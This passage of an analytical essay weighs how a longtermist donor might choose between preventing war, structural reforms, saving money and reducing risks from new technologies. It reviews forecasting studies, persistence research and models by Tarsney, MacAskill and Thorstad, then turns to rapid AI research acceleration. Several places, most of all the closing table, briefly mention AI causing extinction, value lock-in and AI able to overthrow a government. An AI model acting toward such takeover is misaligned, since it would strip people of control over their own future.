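Experts disagree about what prevents war, so a donor could fund a policy that makes it more likely. Larger nuclear arsenals might make great-power wars less likely but far worse when they happen. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* found no clear effect from trade, a popular remedy, when it repeated an earlier analysis using full-scale wars instead of lesser military disputes.

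Clare guesses that reducing the chance of conflict is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. Less conflict would lower the risk along all five routes, but if these are about equally important, five times the benefit at ten times the difficulty is only half as good as working on one specific risk. Clare recommends that most people work on a specific risk unless they are unusually well suited to preventing war, but warns that this calculation is very rough.

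Ord puts the existential risk from AI this century at 10%, six times his figure for great-power war. By these estimates, a grant that removed a thousandth of the existential risk from war would do as much good as one that removed a six-thousandth of the risk from AI.

The best opportunities to reduce the risk of war may be more specific than promoting peace in general. Slow messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev made the Cuban Missile Crisis more dangerous, so the two governments set up a direct line afterward. Clare suggests funding similar work on crisis management, better controls on nuclear weapons, and training for experts in both China and AI. The Pugwash conferences are the most encouraging precedent because they may have helped produce two arms treaties for very little money.

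Our donor would struggle to tell whether such a grant had worked. Even if the grant does nothing and the yearly risk of a great-power war stays at 2%, there is an 82% chance that the next ten years will pass without one.

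## Forecasting and persistence studies

A donor who can't see whether a grant worked has to rely on forecasts of what it will do. People who favour structural forces often call them the safer choice, because growth, population and war change slowly and their effects last. Researchers have tested the first part of that claim by scoring old forecasts, and the second by looking for lasting effects of events from centuries ago.

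### Forecasts for 25 years ahead

In a 2015 book, the psychologist Philip Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or the economy ten years ahead, beyond the very obvious. In 1988 and 1997, he had asked specialists and other well-informed people for forecasts of up to 25 years ahead, which could test this claim. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored these forecasts once the 25 years had passed.

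The questions were about things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. One set covered which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons. The other, used only in 1997, covered where borders would change or regions would break away. For each case, forecasters estimated the chance of the event happening within 5, 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, the event happened in five of the 42 nuclear cases and nine of the 40 border cases.

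The main measure was the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' average score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Score for giving every case the average rate | about 0.08 | about 0.13 |
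| Specialists' false alarms, among forecasts above 50% | 23% | 24% |
| Others' false alarms, among forecasts above 50% | 45% | 27% |
| Rise in error per extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it clearly better than everyone else, and not just because they predicted it more often. Specialists in secession and border disputes had no advantage in their own field. Everyone found border changes harder to forecast than proliferation, and their errors on borders grew two and a half times as fast with each additional year they forecast ahead.

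This evidence is thin. It comes from 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. They gave probabilities in steps of a tenth and were told to round very small chances down to zero, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues accept that sceptics can attribute the successes to easy questions in a calm period.

The study is also some evidence against the view that structural forces are easier to foresee. Questions about war and secession, which are among the oldest of those forces, were harder to forecast than questions about the spread of nuclear weapons, a dangerous technology. But nuclear weapons were more than 40 years old by 1988, so the study doesn't show that anyone can forecast a technology that people are still inventing.

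Many of the forecasters also underestimated how quickly a steady risk builds up. In Clare's figures, a 2% yearly risk of war adds up to 80% over 80 years. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised their forecasts for later years by too little. A donor who judges slow dangers intuitively could make the same mistake and undervalue work on them.

A good score can also mislead when the event is rare and terrible. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance, on average, that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but if somebody had, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 to the others' 0.73. Both groups put the chance over the next 100 years at about 40%.

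Other old forecasts don't help much. In a 2019 review for Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that many long-range forecasts were too vague to score. One clear forecast, made in 1980, was that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which was only 3% or 4% too high. But nobody has a collection of scored forecasts made more than a century ahead, let alone 10,000 years.

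### Forecasts of extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked people to forecast dangers to humanity up to 2100. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Most of the others were specialists in a particular risk. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, above all about AI. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

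Participants then spent four months discussing their reasons, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side persuaded the other much. A good argument that was easy to check should have won some people over, so the disagreement probably rests on deeper assumptions about how the world works. The article *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* is harsher and compares the long-range answers to opinion polls.

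The tournament also included short-range questions, and the institute checked those in 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmark tests, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and the specialists about 25%.

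The extinction figures therefore record what people believed in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and are not a sensible estimate for a donor to use now. The institute found no clear link between how accurate people were on the short-range questions and how much they worried about extinction, so the specialists' smaller errors about progress don't show that they were right about extinction. Someone can foresee fast progress and still be wrong about whether it kills anyone. As with nuclear war, a few years without a catastrophe can't settle the question either.

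### What would a grant change?

These forecasts are all about what will happen, whereas our donor needs to know what a grant would change. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, illustrates the difference with the number of stars in the observable universe a billion years from now. It's easy to predict that there will be more than 100 and fewer than 10<sup>100</sup>, but hard to change the number, for roughly the same reason. Pointing a laser at the sky has a foreseeable effect a billion years later, because the light will still be crossing some distant region of space, but that effect doesn't matter to anyone.

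David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt discuss long-range prediction in *What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?*, a chapter of the 2025 collection edited by Greaves and colleagues. Bernard also tried to measure how quickly forecasts of an action's effects get worse as they extend further into the future, in Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*. Bernard used data from randomised trials in development economics with results from 1 to 20 years later, predicted the later results statistically, and compared the predictions with the actual results. The errors grew gradually and roughly linearly over time.

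Less reliable forecasts deserve less weight. Suppose a donor starts out assuming that programmes have no effect on average at some future date, though some help and some harm. The donor then receives a forecast for one programme. The best estimate is the forecast multiplied by this weight:

weight = variance of real effects / (variance of real effects + variance of forecast errors)

Bernard extended the trend far beyond 20 years and found that the weight falls to 10% after 561 years and to 1% after 6,168 years. The same report elsewhere gives 1,600 and 18,000 years, and Bernard warns that other modelling choices lead to very different answers.

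The first pair of figures fits a simple curve, 1 / (1 + t/62), where t is the number of years. If a programme's forecast benefit is the same every year, the first 10,000 years are worth about 317 years of benefit at full weight, and the first million years are worth about 600. Making the future a hundred times longer only roughly doubles the total, which weakens arguments that rely on the length of the future.

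But the curve assumes that real effects vary by the same amount at every date. If some programmes' effects keep growing, a forecast of a large distant effect deserves more weight than the curve gives it. Trials of development programmes are also a poor guide to extinction, because we can tell without a statistical model that an extinct species will probably stay extinct.

### Traces of the distant past

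An effect can last even if nobody could have foreseen it. Economists look for lasting effects by comparing present-day places that had different experiences centuries ago. In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008), Nathan Nunn used shipping records and documents about enslaved people's ethnic origins to estimate how many people each present-day African country lost between 1400 and 1900. Countries that lost more people for their size were generally poorer in 2000.

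Nunn found that the regions that lost the most people to the slave trade seem to have been among the more developed ones, which is evidence against the explanation that poor regions sold more people. The link with poverty also remained when he used each country's distance from the overseas slave markets, which affected how many people traders took but presumably didn't affect later incomes in other ways. In later work with Leonard Wantchekon, Nunn found that people whose ancestors' groups lost the most members trust their relatives and neighbours less today, which suggests one way the damage could have lasted.

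The economist Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many results of this kind look much stronger than they are. Neighbouring places tend to be alike in climate, disease, religion and much else, so researchers who treat each place as separate evidence count the same evidence many times.

Suppose a historical event and present-day income have a correlation of 0.4 across 50 countries. If the countries were independent, chance would produce a correlation that strong only about once in 250 tries. If the countries form eight clusters whose members are nearly identical, chance would produce one that strong about once in three tries.

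Kelly checked more than two dozen published studies by replacing the historical variable with random numbers, generated so that nearby places had similar values. These random numbers often fitted modern outcomes better than the real historical data did. A long list of statistically significant findings is therefore weaker evidence for persistence than it appears. This doesn't rule out lasting harm from the slave trades, and a study can pass Kelly's test.

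Even the true findings are of limited use to our donor. The slave trades took millions of people over several centuries, so they are a poor guide to what a grant can do. Economists also study events that seem likely to have had lasting effects, so their studies are little help in estimating how often effects fade. And 500 years is only a twentieth of the time our donor cares about.

### A model of fading influence

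Tarsney asks more directly how much washing out matters by considering actions meant to put the world into a better state and keep it there. Tarsney lists four conditions for such actions to do much good. The better state has to be worth a lot more than the worse one, the action has to make it noticeably more likely, and the better state has to last. The worse state would also have had to last, or the world would soon have improved without any help. Beckstead's light bulb example fails this last condition, while preventing extinction meets it about as well as anything can.

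Sooner or later, some event will probably cancel what the action achieved. If a grant saves humanity from a pandemic and a war kills everyone 3,000 years later, the grant makes no difference after that. The same is true if another intelligent species would have evolved and taken our place. Tarsney assumes that such events arrive at a constant yearly rate, r, so the chance that the grant still matters after t years is

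e<sup>−rt</sup>

If influence has a 0.1% chance of being lost each year, it lasts 1,000 years on average. Its chance of surviving is 50% after 693 years and 37% after 1,000 years. After our donor's 10,000 years, it is about one in 22,000, the same as humanity's chance of surviving a constant 0.1% annual risk for that long.

To see whether that is long enough, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Giving the money to people in extreme poverty produces about 3,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is to spend it on reducing existential risk. Tarsney's deliberately pessimistic guess is that if everyone on Earth did only this for the next 1,000 years, humanity's chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point. Since $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, it raises the chance by 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>.

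Tarsney counts only the benefits that come more than 1,000 years from now. If humanity stays on Earth and produces six billion years of healthy life every year, then at a rate of 0.1% the grant is worth

2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> × 6 billion × 1,000 = 0.12 years of healthy life

So the cash does 25,000 times as much good.

In Tarsney's other model, people start to settle space 1,000 years from now, spreading in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports 300 million people on average. At a rate of 0.1%, the grant is now worth about 3.5 years of healthy life, which is still about 870 times less than the cash. At lower rates, space makes far more difference:

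| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Average duration | Value if humanity stays on Earth (cash = 1) | Value if humanity settles space (cash = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 0.000004 | 0.000004 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.00004 | 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 0.0004 | 11 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 0.004 | 111,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 0.04 | 158 million |

On Earth, the grant is worth ten times as much if its influence lasts ten times as long. In space, settlers who have ten times as long can also travel ten times as far and reach up to 1,000 times as many stars. The grant can therefore become 10,000 times as valuable, at least while the settlers are still in the Milky Way.

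The grant beats the cash if cancelling events happen less often than about once every 5,500 years with space settlement, or once every 25 million years without it. In the published version, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), Tarsney compares the grant with a stronger competitor, vitamin A supplements. The grant then wins only if cancelling events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years, even with space settlement.

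This looks bad for longtermists who don't expect humanity to leave Earth, but much of it comes from the pessimistic guess about what $1 million can do. Tarsney mentions that Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that $100 billion could cut extinction risk by one percentage point. On that estimate, $1 million does five million times as much as Tarsney assumed. The grant is then worth 200 times as much as the cash, even if humanity never leaves Earth and influence lasts only 1,000 years on average, so whether the grant works at all can matter more than whether its effects fade.

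### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Nobody knows the real rate of cancelling events, and averaging over the possible rates favors the grant. A donor might accept Tarsney's pessimistic guess and give space settlement only a one-in-1,000 chance. If settlement does happen, the donor might see a further one-in-1,000 chance that cancelling events come only once in a million years, and otherwise put the rate at 0.1%. On these assumptions, the grant is worth 158 times as much as the cash.

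Almost all of that value comes from a scenario with a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Even in that scenario, the grant has only a 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> chance of saving humanity. When Tarsney adds small chances of much faster space travel and of stars that power vast numbers of simulated minds, the grant's value rises to at least 14 billion times that of the cash.

Tarsney is uneasy about this result and calls such probabilities Pascalian, after Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs everything else. On these pessimistic numbers, a donor who simply maximises expected value should fund the grant, but one who ignores chances below one in a trillion should give the cash away. With more hopeful guesses about the grant and space, the second donor would prefer to give the cash away only if they ignored chances as large as about one in 100 million. Tarsney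 doesn't claim to know where such a cut-off should be, or whether there should be one.

### Nudging a predictable trend

Tarsney's example is existential risk, but the same formula applies to better institutions or values. Their effects probably fade faster, because later generations can repeal a law or abandon a norm. Researchers haven't measured either rate, but if events cancel a reform's influence at a rate of 1% a year, the chance that it still matters after 1,000 years is one in 22,000. To do as much good on Earth as something that fades at 0.1% a year, the reform would have to achieve ten times as much in each year that it lasted.

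Economic growth fits the model less neatly, because the model describes a switch between two lasting states, while faster growth is what Ord calls an advancement or a speed-up. Tarsney also points out that an effect can survive any amount of random change. If the quality of a society's values is equally likely to rise or fall by one step each century, raising it from two to three raises its expected level by one step forever, even though no historian could detect the difference after a few thousand years. The effect fades only if something pulls society back towards its old path.

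Trends are often predictable because they resist change, which is a problem for work on structural forces. Forecasts of the world's population in 2000 were accurate partly because no government or charity was likely to change it much. The forces that are easiest to forecast may therefore be among the hardest to influence. A donor who wants to work on population or growth needs evidence that a particular programme changes the trend and that the change lasts, which an accurate projection doesn't provide.

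David Manheim argues in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (2025) that the likely sources of existential risk are well known and that people have at least some ways to reduce them, if only by not causing them. He thinks other attempts to improve the long-run future would probably help in some possible futures and do harm in others, and that nobody knows which is more likely. One commenter replied with a list of successful movements. Like the abolitionists, most of them won specific changes in their own time, so they are better evidence for targeted reform than for work on slow trends.

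People who focus on technology risks have more trouble with foresight. In the 2022 tournament, even good forecasters badly misjudged the speed of AI, and a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which Tarsney cites, found that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses. But our donor doesn't need to predict when a dangerous technology will arrive as precisely as a forecasting contest requires. Safety research that is ready ten years early can still prevent a disaster, as long as it applies to the systems people eventually build. The donor does need good reason to think that the danger is real and that the research would reduce it, and neither Tetlock's data nor Nunn's can provide that.

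## Arguments about whether the present is unusually influential

Reducing a real and preventable danger may not be the best use of a donor's money this year. The donor could invest the grant and let better-informed people spend it later, or could work on growth, population or peace, which matter in every century. Putting technology risks first makes most sense if people alive now can affect the far future much more than people at most other times. Derek Parfit believed they can. In 2011 he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", because humanity has to use its new powers wisely over the next few centuries to survive.

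People who believe the present is unusually influential usually do so for one of two reasons. Some think we are in a time of perils, the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase for a period when existential risk is high but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through it. Others expect a lock-in, for instance because AI far more intelligent than people could let whoever controls it make their values permanent.

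### MacAskill's case against the hinge

*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) argues that Parfit's hinge claim is probably wrong. It measures how influential a time is by how much expected good someone could do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. Influence in this sense depends partly on knowledge, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed all of history was not influential if they had no way of knowing that they could. On this definition, the hinge claim is that we are among the most influential people ever, perhaps the top million, in a civilisation that will go on to settle other stars.

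MacAskill thinks that before looking at any evidence, you should treat yourself as a random pick from everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential people is one in 100 million. If people settle even a small part of the galaxy, the chance could be one in a million trillion.

MacAskill thinks we should be as suspicious of an argument that puts us at the hinge of history as we would be of a supposedly shuffled pack of cards dealt in perfect order. Any particular order of a shuffled pack is astronomically unlikely, so improbability alone doesn't make us doubt what we see, but perfect order makes us suspect that nobody shuffled the cards. Even if only one in 1,000 people who aren't at the hinge wrongly concluded that they were, a prior of one in 100 million would make that conclusion wrong about 99,999 times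 out of 100,000.

People find their own times important because they can see what is happening around them. MacAskill's example is Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The example is awkward because the unification of China did matter for a very long time.

Strong evidence could still overcome the low prior. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence by how many times more likely it is if a claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill puts this ratio at about three for a trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance. Raising the probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a ratio of about ten million, but the arguments about AI and engineered pathogens are mostly informal.

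MacAskill also argues from the trend of improving knowledge. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, that mice grew out of piles of straw, and that slavery was natural. We would rather this person had saved money for us than spent it on the causes of the day. The same is true, less obviously, of someone in 1970, who hadn't heard of nuclear winter. If knowledge keeps improving, people in 2200 will probably feel the same way about us, so he concludes that altruists should generally invest for later.

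### Replies about the prior

Ord objected to the prior when MacAskill first posted the argument online. He argued that earlier periods should get more weight because extinction or a permanent lock-in can happen only once, and if it happens early, no later century can be decisive. If every period has the same unknown chance of a decisive event, and n periods have passed without one, a standard rule gives the next period a chance of 1 / (n + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about one in 2,000. If Ord counts lives instead of years, the chance rises to about 5%, because around one in 20 of all the people who have ever lived are alive now.

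MacAskill replied that the answer from Ord's rule depends heavily on when the count begins, and that the rule would have given the first human a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever. Ord would apply it only to events that prevent later ones of the same kind, which seems a fair restriction. The larger difference is that Ord's 5% is the chance that something decisive happens, whereas MacAskill asks whether a donor could do anything about it.

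Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found a problem with MacAskill's definition of the hinge, which assumes that humanity goes on to have an enormous future. If we knew that we lived at such a hinge, we would already know that humanity would survive, so there would be no need to prevent extinction. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, that our survival is in doubt.

Mogensen therefore allows for the chance that the future is short. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people then alive are the last, the prior of being in the top million is at least

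10% × (1 million / 7.7 billion) = about 1 in 77,000

Raising that prior to one in ten takes evidence that is about 8,600 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. That is still a lot of evidence for informal arguments to provide, but the factor is over a thousand times smaller than MacAskill's ten million.

In *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that MacAskill should be surprised by how early we live, more than by how influential our time might be. If humanity has a vast future, it is already astonishing that we are among the first 100 billion people. About a tenth of those people are alive today, so being in the most influential century is only about ten times more surprising than being this early. Unless the future is short or we live in a simulation, the evidence that we are early is overwhelming,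 and Shlegeris thinks that once we accept it, it isn't strange that we also have unusual influence.

MacAskill agrees that our time is unusual. Everyone lives on one planet, where a single disaster can reach them all. The world economy is also tiny compared with that of a civilisation spread across many stars, so each dollar is a larger share of the whole. He thinks the best argument that the present is unusually influential is that growth is far too fast to last. If there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of rapid growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within roughly the 10,000 years around us. But rapid growth is no reason to think this century is more influential than the next few. The new weapons that Ord points to are no reason either, although they set the years since 1945 apart from all earlier history.

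### Spending now or saving

The economist Philip Trammell has made the fullest case for patient philanthropy, which means saving money to give later. In an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), he starts from compound interest, as Franklin did. At a real return of 5%, $1,000 becomes about $130,000 in 100 years and $17 million in 200.

Doing good may get more expensive while a donor waits, but Trammell expects invested money to grow faster than the cost because most investors are impatient. Suppose they earn 6% a year while the cost of doing a given amount of good rises by 4%. The 2% difference compensates investors for waiting. A donor who doesn't mind waiting can do 2% more good next year, or about seven times as much in a century. Land prices show how little people care about the distant future. A 100-year lease on a property costs about 90% as much as buying it outright, so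 someone who buys it and leases it out for a century pays only about 10% of the price to own it after that.

Supporters set up a patient philanthropy fund in 2021 with $1 million and a goal of $100 million, according to Inside Philanthropy (2021). Trammell, who helps manage it, expects it to do the most good when need suddenly rises or other funding falls.

One reply is that our time needn't be the most influential ever, only influential enough to justify spending now. MacAskill answers that if some later time is even better, the donor should save the money for then. But the money could be stolen, lost in a war or diverted by trustees with other ideas before then, and Franklin's funds fell well short of his targets even though they survived. Trammell therefore accepts that spending now could be right if this century is merely the most important of the next ten or so, although he isn't convinced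 that it is.

How much a donor gains by waiting depends on what the money is for. Suppose a fund earns 5% a year and has a 1% chance each year of being lost. After 100 years it is worth 48 times as much on average. But influence over a treaty or an AI company may depend on the donor's share of the world's wealth. If returns are only one percentage point above economic growth, that share would grow 2.7-fold in a century without the risk of loss, and the 1% yearly risk cancels that gain on average.

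Trammell also points out that a critical period several centuries long would still favour saving. If the next 400 years were all equally critical, the donor could invest until year 350 and then spend far more. The case for spending at once is therefore strong if AI could cause a lock-in within ten or twenty years, but much weaker if the danger is spread evenly over the next few hundred.

Direct spending and investment are also harder to tell apart than they look. Mogensen objects that MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending. Training AI safety researchers could count as either. *Patient vs urgent longtermism* similarly argues that a donor can invest by giving money away. Mogensen adds that the historical trend doesn't favour saving unless the benefits of spending have risen faster than the benefits of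 saving. If both have risen equally, people in 1600 would have faced the same choice we do.

### Thorstad's constant-risk model

Saving money for later works only if people survive to spend it, so a high risk of extinction seems to make preventing extinction more urgent. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that high risk can make it less urgent.

His starting point is a simple model from Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, each carries the same extinction risk r, and nothing has value after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

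v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r) / r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. It adds f × r to the chance of getting through this century. Getting through is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r) / r for all the later ones, which adds up to v / r. The project is therefore worth

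f × r × v / r = f × v

The risk cancels out. Here is what happens when f is a tenth:

| Risk per century | Risk this century after the cut | Added chance of getting through | Value of getting through | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 2 points | 5v | 0.1v |
| 2% | 1.8% | 0.2 points | 50v | 0.1v |
| 0.2% | 0.18% | 0.02 points | 500v | 0.1v |

The project is more likely to save humanity in the more dangerous world, but humanity doesn't last as long afterwards. Even removing this century's risk entirely would gain only v, the value of one century. If the project instead cuts the risk by one percentage point, it gains less in the more dangerous world, because the gain is 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%.

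Thorstad considers several ways to restore the larger payoff. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century gains only 0.56v. The gain is larger if each century is more valuable than the last. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might while people spread through space in all directions, cutting this century's risk alone by a tenth gains about 60v. But Thorstad doubts that people would keep expanding this way, partly because demographers expect the population to shrink.

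These gains are small only compared with the trillions of lives that longtermists hope for. Suppose a century contains ten billion lives and, as Todd estimated in 2017, $100 billion could cut extinction risk by one percentage point. If the risk is otherwise constant at 20% per century, that gains 5% of a century, or 500 million lives, at $200 each. Bed nets cost about $5,000 per life saved. But on Tarsney's deliberately pessimistic guess about what $1 million can do, each life would cost about $1 billion. Thorstad accepts that reducing the risk could still be quite valuable, but under his model the stakes are no longer so large that a donor hardly needs to check whether a project works.

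### How the time of perils changes the answer

The gain can become vast if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls to q for good. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + f × r × (1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> × v(1 − q) / q

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and is never more than f × v. The second part is the added chance of getting through this century, times the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones, times the value of the safe future that follows. With r at 20% and f at a tenth, Thorstad's formula gives these gains:

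| Later risk per century (q) | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 27v | 0.1v |

The case for making risk reduction an overwhelming priority depends on the danger being brief and the later risk being tiny. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The one who faces this for a weekend should spend nearly everything on staying alive. The one who faces it for a year will almost certainly die regardless, and so has more reason to enjoy the time left.

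Our donor doesn't have to be confident that the perils will end soon. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever, and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% after two centuries. The expected gain is about 1.7v, or 17 times the gain if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. The case where the risk falls contributes more to the expected gain than the case where it stays constant, unless the probability of a fall is below about one in 1,600. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity has almost no chance of lasting that long unless the risk falls, so anyone who shares Beckstead's view must take seriously the possibility that it will.

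### Why the risk might fall

Those who hope that risk will fall need to explain what would cause the fall, since a more advanced civilisation could just as easily invent worse weapons. Thorstad examines three possible causes and finds none convincing.

Settling space would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates that natural risks are only a tiny part of the total risk. A colony on Mars would do little against hostile AI or a pathogen that someone could bring there. Settlements around other stars might have years of warning, but they will probably not exist for millennia. Space settlement would also depend on structural forces. MacAskill thinks that slow growth and a falling population could keep people mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, in which case settlement would come too late to shorten the time of perils.

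Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad questions how much that could achieve, taking political unity as an example. A country with 5% of the world's people has 5% of the lives at stake, so a world government would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. But cutting the risk from 20% to 0.1% would require a 200-fold reduction. Thorstad also doubts proposals to make governments more patient, such as citizens' assemblies for future generations, because voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

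The calculation about unity measures only how much governments would care about the risk, but much of the risk comes from rivalry between them. Countries that no longer feared conquest would have less reason to build engineered pathogens or rush unsafe AI, even if they cared no more about the far future than they do today. This way out of the perils therefore depends almost entirely on structural work, such as preventing war and building trust between great powers. It also carries a danger, because a world government could become a permanent tyranny.

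The third hope is that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad calls Aschenbrenner's version of this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but objects that it attributes the risk to consumption, while the feared dangers come from new technology. He also doubts that governments will spend enough, since each country would rather leave the job to others. His third objection is that safety research can itself be dangerous, because the ability to deflect asteroids could also be used to send one towards Earth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model makes technology the source of the risk, which answers the first objection but not the other two. In their main example, humanity probably survives even though the risk falls only slowly after its peak, so survival doesn't require a sudden drop.

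Ending the time of perils sooner would be worth a lot. If the risk is 20% per century until humanity reaches safety, getting there 11 years earlier raises the chance of surviving to that point by about 2.5%, the same as cutting this century's risk by a tenth. Faster growth is an unpromising way to gain those 11 years, since Ord thinks gaining even one would take a lot of work. Getting a treaty or an international inspectorate in place a decade earlier would be more promising.

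In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the time of perils. Bostrom has suggested that a single system or government with very advanced AI could manage every other danger. Less drastically, AI might help people detect new diseases and enforce treaties. Many people who work on AI safety expect the risk to fall mainly for this reason, so Thorstad's argument does not address their strongest case. If they are right, AI is the largest danger but also the means of ending it, and humanity may have to get through the transition only once. If the risk is 20% in one dangerous century and 0.01% in each century after it, cutting the 20% risk by a tenth is worth 200v.

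Of all these routes, protective AI depends least on slow structural change. But it requires that the great powers not race each other to build AI over the next few years, that AI become powerful enough soon, and that its developers keep control of it.

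## What rapid AI progress does to the case for structural forces

How soon AI becomes that powerful affects every option on our donor's list, including those unrelated to AI. A programme to raise birth rates or improve schools may take 30 years to show results. If AI remakes society in ten years, those results may no longer be needed when they arrive.

### How fast AI is moving

From August to October 2026, staff from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, worked inside the AI company Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's models are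 improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, for example, other factors alone would have raised it by only 20%. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the explanation. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

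The speed-up in researchers' own work is probably much larger than twofold, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. AI progress comes from more computing power and better software. Suppose each normally contributes half. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Improving software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the labour increases, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times as much labour.

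Cotra's own range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at individual tasks at another leading company. In October, OpenAI's AI agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But their abilities are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

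### From faster research to forecasts

These results have greatly shortened some people's forecasts. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

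Patel changed his mind largely because AI improved so quickly at mathematics. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the subject, in 88 hours. Ord objects that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions or discovering new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies don't need it to do either. They mostly want to know which changes make training cheaper or models smarter, and a persistent system can find many such changes by trying one idea after another.

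Other forecasts come from a debate in Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, and from an interview described by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*:

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | One-in-three chance within a year of AI able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows development |
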